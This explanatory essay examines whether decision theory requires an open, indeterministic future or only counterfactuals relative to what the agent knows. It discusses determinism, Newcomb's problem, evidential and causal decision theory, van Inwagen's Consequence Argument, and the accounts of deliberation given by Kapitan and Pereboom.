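# Does decision theory need an open future, or only counterfactuals based on what the agent knows?

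## The question and the terms it depends on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when it cares about their results. In the standard method, the agent works out what would happen under each option, puts a value on every possible result, weights the values by probability and takes the option with the highest total. This comparison is harder to understand if the world is deterministic, because the past and the laws of nature then rule out every option except the one the agent will take. Philosophers have long argued over what the agent is comparing in that case, and researchers trying to specify ideal decision procedures for computer programs have since joined the argument.

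Suppose Ana has raised her hand for a motion that needs her vote to pass. Before the teller reaches her row, she considers lowering her hand. She thinks, "If I lowered it, the motion would fail," and she keeps it up because she wants the motion to pass. Now suppose that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, entails that her hand stays up at that moment. The difficulty is to say what she was thinking about when she considered lowering her hand.

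The actual past and the actual laws together rule out Ana's hand being down, so she was not thinking about a way that past could have continued under those laws. Anyone who supposes that she lowers her hand must therefore change something in the past, let a law fail somewhere, or interpret the supposition differently, for instance as a statement about what Ana knows.

The same difficulty arises for a program. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a deterministic decision procedure that runs in a deterministic environment and will select exactly one action. They ask which other actions it "could have taken", and how to construct an imagined environment in which a deterministic part does something it does not do. They judged that no satisfactory theory of this kind of reasoning existed at the time.

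### Determinism and predetermined choices

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails its state at every other time. If determinism is true and Ana raises her hand, then any world with our laws in which her hand is down differs from the actual world at every earlier moment. This is because any complete earlier state that the two worlds shared would, together with the laws, entail that her hand is raised.

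The definition covers the whole world rather than just the particular causes of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives several reasons for this. First, a football game on television may send Ted to the fridge for a beer, but only if no asteroid is about to hit the house, his phone does not ring with bad news, and endless other conditions hold. Second, local causes do not seem to threaten Ted's control over what he does. His thirst and his fond memory of other Saturdays are good reasons to get a beer, whereas the state of the world in 1900 is far outside his control. Third, a smaller region may not include every cause. Starlight that makes a woman linger outside tonight was still beyond the solar system a month ago.

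People often confuse determinism with fatalism and predictability. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. If the motion were fated to pass, it would pass whether or not Ana kept her hand up. Under determinism, it passes because she keeps her hand up, and her deliberation helps bring that about. A world like ours could also be determined even though no being inside it could have the computing power to work out its whole future, and parts of an undetermined world could still be highly predictable.

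Indeterminism, the denial of determinism, could be true in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes probabilistic laws, which give things of one kind an objective chance below 1 of being of another kind. It also describes laws that don't cover everything, so that some things or some behaviour (free human actions, on certain views) fall under no law at all. The future is open when the past and the laws leave more than one continuation physically possible.

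The future can be open in some respects without Ana's choice being open. A choice is predetermined if past facts and the laws entail it, which is possible even in a partly chancy world. The encyclopedia's entry on determinism gives an artificial but useful example in which the laws are deterministic except that particles are spontaneously created, only once every thousand years in a volume of space a thousand light years in radius. Determinism is then strictly false. But if Ana votes in the long stretch between two such events, the state of the world on the previous day may still entail that her hand stays up, and every worry about her choice remains. Her choice is open only if the same past and the same laws allow her hand to be either raised or lowered.

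A figure such as 99 per cent can describe either an agent's confidence or an objective chance. Ana might be 99 per cent confident that the past determines her to keep her hand up, and her choice may well be predetermined. Alternatively, the past might give a raised hand an objective chance of 99 per cent, in which case lowering it remains physically possible. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) distinguish these cases in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*. They also point out that someone who believes in determinism usually has no idea which of her options the past excludes, and they think she can coherently treat all of them as open while she deliberates.

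### Two meanings of "logical counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were true that may not be. Ana's thought about lowering her hand is one. Writers in the debate about programs, much of which takes place on internet forums, often discuss "logical counterfactuals", a phrase they use for two quite different things.

Some writers use "counterfactual" to mean a hypothesis consistent with what the agent knows. This report calls that an "epistemic counterfactual" to distinguish it from other senses of the word.

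The forum post *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* defines a logical counterfactual as valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with the agent's epistemic state, meaning that the agent does not explicitly know it to be false. In the post's example, someone who has not tried to factorise 3871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that three times the number, 11,613, is then not prime. The supposition contradicts arithmetic, because 3871 is 7 × 553, but this causes no problem until the person does the division. Nobody can use "2 + 2 = 5" in the same way, because everyone knows that it is false and can derive anything from it. Under this criterion, an agent making a choice can suppose each possible output of its own decision procedure until it reaches a decision, after which it can suppose only the actual output.

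Other writers mean an algorithmic counterfactual, which supposes that a fixed computation returns an output it does not in fact return. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) want an agent to ask, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" They compare an agent and an accurate predictor of that agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. We can easily suppose that one calculator is faulty and displays 7337. The agent's question is instead like supposing that the sum itself is 7337, in which case both displays would change and neither calculator would be faulty.

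In the forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong accepts epistemic counterfactuals but doubts algorithmic ones. When several options are consistent with what an agent knows, he has no objection to the agent comparing them and picking the best. But if a function f returns a when given the input x, he says it "doesn't strictly make sense" to ask what the world would be like if f(x) were b, except as a question about an altered model of the world. He prefers to imagine a different function, similar to f, that does return b. This proposal is incomplete because he does not say which similarities count.

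The two meanings are easy to confuse. An earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, opens by claiming that the logical counterfactuals of functional decision theory are more about one's state of knowledge than about the physical state of the universe. This treats Yudkowsky and Soares's algorithmic supposition as epistemic. A commenter under the post contrasts "merely logical" counterfactuals with "real" ones, meaning alternatives that were physically possible given the actual past and laws. So two people may not be disagreeing when one calls logical counterfactuals harmless because ignorance is common and the other calls them incoherent because a function has only one value for each input.

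The sources also disagree about whether decision theory needs only epistemic counterfactuals. The post with the prime number claims that it does, though its author calls the piece a rough sketch and offers no proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is more doubtful and says that calling counterfactuals subjective inventions of the agent "doesn't dissolve the mystery". Someone studying a decision problem from outside can replace one agent with another, but only after dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole where an agent goes. Making this division is most of the task, and an agent inside the problem doesn't start with it already made.

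### Two formulas and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about how to compare options, even setting determinism aside. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value.

The formula for EDT comes from Richard Jeffrey. Armendt states it as a sum over the possible consequences of an action, and with K₁, K₂ and so on for the relevant possibilities it reads:

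V(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | A) · u(A & Kᵢ)

Here A is an option, u is the value of the outcome, and P(Kᵢ | A) is the agent's probability for Kᵢ given that she takes A. The formula measures how good the news would be if she learned that she had taken A.

CDT has several formulations, and the one that recurs in the debate about determinism is David Lewis's. He uses what he calls dependency hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines it, a dependency hypothesis spells out in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent her present options would causally affect, which they would not, and in what way. If K₁, K₂ and so on are hypotheses of this kind, the causal expected value is:

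U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(A & Kᵢ)

The probability of each hypothesis no longer depends on the option. Each hypothesis includes the causal information by listing the outcome that each option would bring about.

The standard case in which the formulas disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. The dependency hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty:

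| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar count as one unit of value, and let the predictor be equally accurate about both kinds of chooser. For EDT, the choice is evidence about the contents:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

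With these prizes, an agent who follows EDT takes one box as long as the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, whatever she is about to do:

U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000 × q

U(two-boxing) = 1,000,000 × q + 1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of q. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both has q = 0.5, so she expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing. If she becomes certain that she will take both boxes, q falls to 0.01 and the expected payoffs drop to $10,000 and $11,000, but the difference is still $1,000.

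One-boxers therefore tend to leave rich, and two-boxers do not. Causal decision theorists reply that this is no reason to one-box. Stalnaker (1980) argues that if a two-boxer had acted differently, she would have changed the fair odds for a bet on the million but not where the million was. Defenders of one-boxing answer that a rule for choosing well should not leave its followers predictably poorer.

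Lewis's formula gives this verdict only if we divide the possibilities into dependency hypotheses. Suppose someone instead divides them into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" and assigns these probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The formula then returns the evidential figures, 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. "The prediction is right" is not a dependency hypothesis because it pairs one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one, as if the choice could change contents that the predictor settled yesterday.

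Newcomb's problem doesn't require determinism, since a predictor could be 99 per cent accurate in an indeterministic world. The problem matters here because an agent has to decide what to hold fixed when she imagines choosing differently. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) holds the contents of the box fixed. But if her choice is predetermined, she cannot consistently imagine choosing differently while also holding the entire past and the laws of nature fixed. Arif Ahmed has turned this into an objection to CDT by devising bets on the past and the laws.

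Determinism raises a different problem for EDT. EDT uses probabilities conditional on each option. Calculating these requires dividing by the option's probability, so they are undefined when that probability is zero. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic environment gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. If Ana had such a description, the formula could not assign a value to lowering her hand. It works for her only because she is uncertain what she will do.

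There are five main answers to the question of what Ana compares when she thinks about lowering her hand:

1. She compares futures that are all physically possible given the actual past and laws, and if only one is possible she has no real choice to make.
2. She compares hypotheses that are consistent with what she knows, and her ignorance of her own choice is enough to make the comparison meaningful.
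3. She compares physical situations that differ slightly from the actual one in their past or their laws, and such counterfactuals can be true even if determinism is.
4. She needs no counterfactuals, because she can compare how good the outcomes are likely to be conditional on each option.
5. She compares what would follow if the computation that produces her choice returned one output or another, wherever in the world that computation takes place.

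## The case that choice requires an open future

If Ana is comparing physically possible futures when she thinks about lowering her hand, then a past that allows only one future leaves her nothing to compare. People have long defended this view. *Sceptical Deliberations* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2020) lists Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote a treatise on fate about 1,800 years ago, among the philosophers who deny that someone can deliberate rationally while believing that she has no real alternatives. A version aimed at decision theory appeared in 2018 in the comments under Chris Leong's LessWrong post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*.

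### The forum argument

Leong's post describes a game in which two players each choose A or B. Both receive 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will choose A. Player 2 hears either that she will inevitably make the same decision as Player 1 or that Player 1 will definitely choose A. Both statements are true, and she should choose A whichever one she hears. But after hearing the first, she imagines Player 1's choice changing along with her own, while after hearing the second, she treats that choice as fixed.

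Leong ties counterfactuals to the agent's knowledge because the two cases are physically identical apart from what Player 2 hears. He adds that once we specify precisely what happened, every strict counterfactual is impossible, because "the only thing that is possible is what actually happened."

A commenter objects to this last step. Together with later comments on the same side, the objection amounts to the following argument, in which "utility" means the value of an outcome to the agent:

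1. If determinism is true, there are no real counterfactuals, since only one future is physically possible.
2. Whether determinism is true is an empirical question, which nobody can settle by reflecting on decision theory.
3. So decision theorists may not assume that every counterfactual is merely a hypothesis consistent with what someone knows.
4. An agent with real alternatives can gain utility by choosing a better future, but an agent without them is stuck with a predetermined utility.
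5. So an agent who treats choosing as finding out which world she is in gives up utility that she might have had.

The first premise follows from the definitions. The second is a fair criticism of Leong's remark. Suppose an undetermined coin toss comes up heads. Tails is then inconsistent with what happened, but it was possible before the toss. If Leong means that nothing except the actual outcome was ever possible, his claim requires determinism, which he doesn't argue for.

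But his game doesn't depend on determinism, because Player 2 would reason the same way from the two statements even if Player 1 had arrived at A by an undetermined process. And step 3 shows only that real counterfactuals may exist, which is much weaker than the claim that an agent can't choose without them.

One reply in the thread is that results for deterministic situations usually extend easily to probabilistic ones. The response is that if you must calculate probabilities "because more than one thing can actually happen", you already live in a world with an open future. That is true of objective chances, but a probability can also express someone's confidence about something already settled, such as which card is on top of a shuffled deck.

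Another commenter brings up the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. This world is deterministic, but someone could build a working computer inside it. The commenter asks how best to implement decision-making agents there, and concludes from this that determinism is irrelevant to decision theory. On this view, an agent doesn't need real counterfactuals. The argument is persuasive only if some agents in a deterministic world would do better than others because of how they decide, which seems inconsistent with premise 4.

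### Two machines and a predetermined payoff

Suppose two deterministic machines are each offered $5 or $10. One compares the payoffs and takes the larger, while the other takes whichever is listed first.

| | List reads "$5, $10" | List reads "$10, $5" | Average if the two lists are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that compares payoffs | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Machine that takes the first item | $5 | $10 | $7.50 |

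The machine's construction, the list and the laws together determine how much it receives, so every payoff in the table is predetermined. The comparing machine still receives $2.50 more on average because it compares. Premise 4 is therefore false if being "stuck" with a predetermined utility means that the agent's way of deciding has no effect on what it gets, which is fatalism rather than determinism.

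The premise is true on a narrower reading. According to one of the comments, physics can prevent an agent from choosing a logically possible action that yields more. This happens to the list-taking machine when the list begins with $5. The $10 is on offer, but the machine's construction and the laws of physics prevent the machine from taking it.

The table doesn't remove this difficulty. It compares two machines, whereas a decision theory is supposed to compare two options for one agent. It also leaves open what the comparing machine is evaluating when it reads "$5", since its construction rules out taking the $5 just as firmly. We could say that the table is useful to a designer who is deciding which machine to build. But if the designer's choice is predetermined too, she is comparing two acts of which only one is physically possible, and she is in Ana's position. (Indeterminism might not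 help the list-taking machine either, because chance could just as well make the comparing machine take the $5.)

Step 5 fails for a different reason. The comment behind it describes an agent who is trying "only to find out which world you are in", and another comment adds that one would expect a businessman to make more money than a scientist. The comparing machine behaves like the businessman. It ranks the two amounts and takes the larger without trying to predict itself, and someone who regards her alternatives as merely consistent with her knowledge can do the same. The comment is a reasonable warning to anyone who replaces choosing with self-prediction, but neither determinism nor Leong's view requires doing so.

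### The Consequence Argument

The narrower reading of premise 4 relies on the claim that an agent cannot do what the past and the laws of nature exclude. The best-known defence of that claim is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He argues that nobody has any choice about the remote past or the laws of nature, so if our actions follow from them, nobody has any choice about those actions either.

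The formal version uses an operator N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. The symbol □ means "it is necessary that". Van Inwagen uses two rules of inference:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np. No one has a choice about what is necessarily true.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If no one has a choice about p, or about the fact that q is true if p is, then no one has a choice about q.

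Let L be the laws, let H be the statement that Ana's hand stays up, and let P₀ be the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people. (The state of the world in 1900 would not do here, because people alive then may have had some choice about it.) The argument then runs:

1. □((P₀ & L) → H), by determinism
2. □(P₀ → (L → H)), from 1 by logic
3. N(P₀ → (L → H)), from 2 by Alpha
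4. NP₀, because no one has a choice about the remote past
5. N(L → H), from 3 and 4 by Beta
6. NL, because no one has a choice about the laws
7. NH, from 5 and 6 by Beta

The same reasoning applies to every true statement about what anyone does. Defenders of the argument tend to treat lines 4 and 6 as obvious. In *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, Pećnjak and Anić (2026) simply assume that the past and the laws are beyond any agent's control. David Lewis held that line 6 is false in one sense of "having a choice about the laws".

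In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson instead attacked the argument's rules, Alpha and Beta. Suppose Ana has a coin that she could toss but doesn't, and that the result of any toss would be a matter of chance. She has no choice about whether "the coin does not land heads" is true, because she could not have made it land heads. The same goes for "the coin does not land tails". But she does have a choice about whether both statements are true, since she could have made one of them false by tossing the coin. Alpha and Beta jointly imply that if no one has a choice about p and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about "p and q". So at least one of the rules is wrong, and philosophers usually blame Beta. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by changing his definition of having a choice.

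Even a sound version of the Consequence Argument would establish a conclusion only about Ana's powers, so it wouldn't by itself show that decision theory needs an open future. It doesn't follow that she is irrational when she compares two options, particularly if she has never heard of determinism. To show that she is irrational, we would need a premise about what a deliberating person must believe.

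### The charge of inconsistent beliefs

Van Inwagen supplied such a premise in the same book. He held that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something unless she believes that it is possible for her to do it. Suppose Ana accepts both determinism and the Consequence Argument:

1. If Ana deliberates about whether to keep her hand up or lower it, she believes that she can do either.
2. Ana believes that her choice is determined, and that she therefore cannot do one of the two.
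3. So if she deliberates, her beliefs are inconsistent.

This is an argument for deliberation incompatibilism, the view that a person cannot deliberate rationally while believing their choice is determined. The argument could succeed even if determinism were false, because it concerns only what Ana believes.

*Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, by Levy, cites two forerunners of the argument, Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet, who both claimed in 1966 that deliberation commits us to a belief in libertarian free will, meaning free choices that require indeterminism. Van Inwagen's first premise is weaker because it requires only that Ana believe she can perform the act, and leaves open what "can" means. He thought every philosopher who had considered deliberation agreed with it.

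Levy rejects this premise, using a case in which an agent faces two doors and knows that one is locked. He thinks she can deliberate because which door she goes through depends on how her deliberation turns out.

The second premise is also open to challenge. A determinist contradicts herself only if she thinks that determinism takes away her alternatives, and many determinists don't think so. Chevarie-Cossette points out that their view could be reasonable even if mistaken. The ancient physician Galen could deliberate rationally about whether to bleed a patient, although he wrongly believed that bloodletting could work.

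Edmund Henden defended deliberation incompatibilism in 2010 by examining what van Inwagen meant by "deliberation". As Pećnjak and Anić explain, van Inwagen's clearest cases are ones where the agent has equally good reasons for two options. Weighing the reasons cannot settle the choice, so she has to add something more to select one. On Henden's account, a serious deliberator assumes that her own extra effort to choose makes the difference. If she also believed that the outcome depended solely on earlier states and events, she would have to regard that effort as pointless.

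Henden locates the determinist's problem in the act of settling on an option once the reasons have run out. He can therefore grant the natural objection that a determinist can list the reasons on each side and see which are stronger.

The most direct reply is that an effort can make a difference even if something earlier determines it. Suppose the comparing machine from the earlier example is offered $10 in a red envelope or $10 in a blue one. It runs a tie-breaking routine and takes the blue envelope. Earlier states determined the routine's result, but the routine was still the part of the machine that determined which envelope it took. Someone who believed her own efforts worked this way would have no reason to skip them, since without them she would not reach a choice. Henden's account also applies most naturally to ties. Ana wants the motion to pass and has a decisive reason to keep her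 hand up, so it is less clear that she needs any extra effort.

Pećnjak and Anić argue for the stronger claim that if determinism is true, nobody deliberates, whatever they believe about determinism. They define deliberation as an extended mental process in which an agent weighs incompatible options and eventually chooses one by her own extra efforts. They require the process to be active, meaning that the agent starts, controls and ends it. But under determinism, they say, earlier states of the world and the laws of nature fix every thought she has and when she has it. She is then only an arena in which the thoughts occur, a metaphor they borrow from the philosopher David Velleman. On their view, a determinist who lived in an indeterministic world and had libertarian free will could deliberate despite her mistaken belief.

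This argument assumes that no one controls a mental process that the past determines. Compatibilists deny this. They would say that Ana controls her deliberation if it responds to her reasons, so that she would drop an argument if she noticed a mistake in it. Pećnjak and Anić require more for control, because they define a "subject" as something that can introduce a causal chain. Their conclusion follows almost immediately from that definition, but it then matters less for decision theory. Even if we stop calling the process in Ana's head "deliberation", it can still go well or badly, and she can still use a theory of how to weigh her options.

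### From deliberating to deciding

Chevarie-Cossette thinks much of this debate has focused on the wrong belief. A determinist may also be a compatibilist, so he sets determinism aside and asks about "leeway", the ability and opportunity to choose among real alternatives. A "leeway sceptic" believes she never has leeway.

He also thinks that van Inwagen's premise is too strong. In his example, James is deciding whether to walk to work along Oxford Street or Divinity Street. James has no belief about whether either street is open, but he assumes for practical purposes that both are, and he is perfectly rational. So a deliberator doesn't need to believe that she has alternatives, though it is still disputed whether she must avoid believing that she has none.

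Beau is deliberating about whether to see *Isle of Dogs* or *The Square* when he learns that one of them is no longer showing, but not which one. He carries on deliberating as if he had learned nothing. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that this is irrational. Seeing either film is consistent with what Beau knows, so the case suggests that rational deliberation requires more of an option than consistency with the agent's knowledge.

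Beau may be irrational because he believes that one of his options is closed, in which case the leeway sceptic is irrational too. Or he may be irrational because he knows that his decision might not get him into the film he picks. Derk Pereboom and others favour this second explanation, which doesn't imply that the sceptic is irrational, because she expects to do whatever she decides.

Chevarie-Cossette tries to break this tie with an argument about decisions:

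1. If a leeway sceptic deliberates rationally about two options, she can rationally decide on one of them.
2. If she can rationally decide on one of them, she does not believe that one of the two (she doesn't know which) is something she cannot do, unless "can" has a merely conditional meaning.
3. If "can" has a merely conditional meaning, leeway scepticism is false.

It follows that leeway sceptics can deliberate rationally only if their scepticism is false. The first premise assumes that deliberation aims at a decision. For example, I cannot rationally deliberate about whether to master Russian or Japanese this weekend, because I could not rationally decide to do either.

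He supports the second premise with a simpler case. There is plainly something wrong with deciding, "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot." We make decisions so that we and other people can plan around them, and nobody can plan around a swim that will not take place. He thinks nearly the same fault appears in "I cannot do one of these two things, I don't know which, but I shall do the first." Someone with a hundred options may proceed if only one is blocked, but not if ninety-nine are. He judges that having one of two options blocked is more like having ninety-nine of a hundred blocked, and admits that if he is wrong, his argument may apply only to sceptics who have enough options.

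His sceptic, Skye, is deciding whether to run or swim. When she decides to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that running was possible, which leaves her better off than Beau. But Chevarie-Cossette finds a gap between her decision and her prediction, during which she has decided to do something that, for all she believes, she may well be unable to do. The gap can last much longer. Suppose Skye decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects for a week that she will not go. Because she is a sceptic, she must also suspect that she cannot go. Someone who believes in leeway can doubt that she will go and still be sure that she could.

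A defender of the sceptic can deny the second premise by distinguishing Skye's case from Beau's. The cinema withdrew a film without regard to what Beau would decide. If he thinks each film is equally likely to be the missing one, he has a 50 per cent chance of seeing whichever he picks. Skye's closed option, by contrast, is whichever one she doesn't choose. She might be 99 per cent confident that she will run if she decides to run, and just as confident that she will swim if she decides to swim.

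The contrast is sharper with a hundred options. If the cinema has withdrawn ninety-nine of a hundred films, Beau's chance of seeing the one he picks falls to 1 per cent. But Skye could believe that ninety-nine of a hundred forms of exercise are impossible and still be 99 per cent confident of carrying out her decision.

The third premise is meant to block one version of this reply. If "Skye can swim" means only that she would swim if she decided to, then Skye has alternatives and should stop calling herself a sceptic. She can respond that she uses "can" to mean what is physically possible given the actual past and laws. In that sense she believes that one option is closed, but she denies that a rational decision requires every option to be open.

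However, her answer relies on the claim that if she decided to swim, she would swim. If the past determines that she will decide to run, this claim is a counterfactual about a decision that the past and the laws of nature rule out. She still needs to explain what the claim means and why it is true.

### An undefined comparison

Alexander Pruss, in a blog post from November 2010, argues that under determinism one side of the comparison has no value at all. He asks us to imagine Fred, who has only your interests in mind and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Ideally, you would like to make the choice that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. Let K be everything Fred knows, let A and B be your options, and let V be how good things turn out for you. Fred compares:

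U(AK) = E[V | A & K]

U(BK) = E[V | B & K]

Here E[V | A & K] is the expected value of V given that A and K are true. A is a better choice than B if U(AK) is larger than U(BK). Usually you don't know K, so you have to estimate the difference between these two values.

Estimating the difference can favour one option even when the other is more likely to have the larger value. In Pruss's example, there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better than B by 1 and a 49 per cent chance that it is worse by 1,000. The expected difference is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 1,000 = −489.49, so B is the safer choice.

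Suppose determinism is true. Fred knows everything that comes before your choice, including the past state of the world and the laws. If these entail that you will choose A, then K is inconsistent with B. The expected value of V given B and K is then undefined, because it is conditional on something impossible, so the difference is undefined too. If K entails that you will choose B, the expected value given A and K is undefined instead. An agent who is certain of determinism knows that this is true of every possible K, so she is trying to estimate a difference that cannot exist. The description of Fred is also inconsistent, because if he knows everything before your choice, he can work out what you will choose.

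Pruss concludes that causal decision theory (CDT), at least, requires agents who disbelieve in determinism. He thinks an agent who merely takes determinism seriously also has a problem, because she must give some weight to cases in which comparing her options makes no sense. He allows that people in a deterministic world could choose rationally if they were wrong about the basic structure of reality. He then adds the premise that we can choose rationally without that mistake, and infers that determinism is false.

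Although this argument and the forum argument both support an open future, this last step conflicts with the forum argument's second premise, that nobody can settle whether determinism is true by reflecting on decision theory. A commenter in the same thread finds it hard to see how such reflection could lead anyone to correct conclusions about the nature of reality. Anyone who agrees has a reason to suspect one of Pruss's premises.

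A likely premise to reject is that U(BK) must be an expected value conditional on B and all of K. A causal decision theorist can instead ask what would have happened if you had chosen B, and let that supposition change something in K. The change could be a small miracle, a possibility Pruss sets aside in a parenthesis.

It is hard to say what should change when we suppose that you had chosen differently. According to *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a blog post about a 2023 proposal by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, two intuitions about this seem incompatible if the laws are deterministic: that no law would have been violated, and that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Many philosophers think that giving up either causes trouble for CDT. Gallow argues that we can keep both, though the post's author is not convinced.

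A second reply is that K need not include everything Fred knows. Pruss treats a dependency hypothesis as a description of everything except your choice and its effects, but the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only full detail about how the things you care about depend on your options. Ana might use the hypothesis that the motion passes if her hand stays up and fails if she lowers it. This hypothesis doesn't describe the state of the world in 1900, so it is consistent with both options and gives each a value.

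Pruss could answer that such a hypothesis only stands in for the complete K, and that there is no point in estimating a comparison that Fred could not make. But Ana doesn't have Fred's information, and if she did, she would already know what she was going to do. Pruss's argument therefore also needs the premise that a comparison can guide someone who doesn't know what she will choose only if it would still make sense to someone who knew.

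## The case that the agent's ignorance is enough

Many philosophers reject the last premise of Pruss's argument. They think Ana's options need to be open only relative to what she knows or believes, and that an agent who already knew what she would choose would have no use for comparing her options. Ana doesn't know what the state of the world in 1900 entails about her hand, so on this view she can compare keeping it up with lowering it even if she is convinced that determinism is true.

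### Openness relative to the agent's beliefs

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, develops this view in detail. He begins with a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. The hiker tells a companion that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that he hasn't made up his mind. He is unaware of anything that will cause him to choose one or the other, and says that "as far as I can tell" the matter is up to him.

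Kapitan draws two conditions from these answers. An agent presumes that an act A is open to her if and only if:

1. she presumes that she would do A if and only if she chose to do A (efficacy), and
2. she presumes that A is contingent relative to any set of her beliefs, meaning that neither "I will do A" nor "I will not do A" follows from them (contingency).

An agent faces a range of alternatives if she presumes that each act is open and that she cannot do them all. Presuming includes taking something for granted, so it need not be conscious.

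To treat an option as open, an agent must believe both that choosing it would be effective and that whether she chooses it is contingent. Suppose Nadia is in an ice cream shop and believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But chocolate gives her a rash and she dislikes the taste, and she believes that this will cause her not to choose it. She therefore doesn't treat chocolate as an open option.

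The contingency condition concerns what the agent takes herself to believe, because people can overlook their own beliefs. Mr Hawkins decides at 10 a.m. to take his son bowling at 3 p.m. By 2 p.m. the plan has slipped his mind, and he wonders whether to play golf at 3. He still believes he will be bowling, in the sense that he would recall the plan if reminded. He is plainly deliberating, though, because he doesn't notice that playing golf conflicts with that belief.

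With this account, Kapitan can answer van Inwagen's charge that a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs. A determinist believes that whatever she does is determined, but she need not believe of any particular act that it is determined, just as someone can believe that one lottery ticket will win without believing of any particular ticket that it will win. To deliberate, she only has to lack a belief about which of her acts the past has settled. She doesn't have to believe that they are undetermined.

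Kapitan tests this with Nadia's choice among the remaining 32 flavours. An astrologer has convinced her that the stars already rule out her choosing one of them, but she doesn't know which. If deliberation required her to believe that every option was undetermined, she would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, since she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a flavour only by choosing it. He thinks going without would also be unreasonable if she believed that the past ruled out every flavour but one. He admits that intuitions clash here and suggests that experimental psychology might have to settle the matter.

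### The room with two doors

Van Inwagen devised a case in which ignorance doesn't seem to be enough. A woman is in a room with two doors. She believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she doesn't know which is which. Her beliefs are consistent with her leaving by either door, yet she seems unable to deliberate about which door to leave by. The philosopher Dana Nelkin observes that she can at most deliberate about which handle to jiggle. The case threatens Kapitan's view because a determinist similarly believes that the past has ruled out every option but one.

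Derk Pereboom's answer is to add a condition about the effects of deliberation. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts Pereboom's two conditions for deliberating rationally among distinct acts:

- Epistemic openness: for each act, the agent is certain neither that she will do it nor that she won't. In addition, her doing it is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the context or, if it isn't, she doesn't believe that there is an inconsistency.
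- Deliberative efficacy: for any two of the acts, A₁ and A₂, she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge A₁ best, then under normal conditions she would do A₁ because of that deliberation. She believes the same about A₂.

A proposition is "settled" for her if she believes it and, for the purpose of deliberating, ignores any doubts she has about it.

The woman in the room satisfies epistemic openness but not deliberative efficacy. The table compares her situation with that of a determinist who knows that both doors are unlocked:

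| | If she judges the left door best | If she judges the right door best |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left door is unlocked | She leaves by the left door | She stays in the room |
| Only the right door is unlocked | She stays in the room | She leaves by the right door |
| Both are unlocked, and the past determines that she will judge the left door best | She leaves by the left door | She leaves by the right door |
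| Both are unlocked, and the past determines that she will judge the right door best | She leaves by the left door | She leaves by the right door |

The woman doesn't know which of the top two rows describes her situation, but in each row one of her possible judgements leaves her stuck. The determinist doesn't know which of the bottom two rows describes her situation, but in both she leaves by whichever door she judges best. Kapitan explains the case the same way, using his own efficacy condition. He adds that if deliberating about which door to try counts as deliberating about which to open, the condition can allow for a mere probability of success.

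However, two cells in the table describe a judgement that the past rules out. If the past determines that the determinist will judge the left door best, it is unclear what makes it true that she would leave by the right door if she judged that one best. Skye, the sceptic who was deciding whether to run or swim, faced the same difficulty. Pereboom's second condition therefore seems to rely on the kind of counterfactual that ignorance was supposed to replace.

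Kapitan can avoid this difficulty because he allows two readings of his efficacy condition. It could mean "if I chose A, I would do it" or "if I choose A, I will do it". On the second reading, the agent only has to be confident, supposing she chooses A, that she will do it, and nothing she knows rules out her choosing A.

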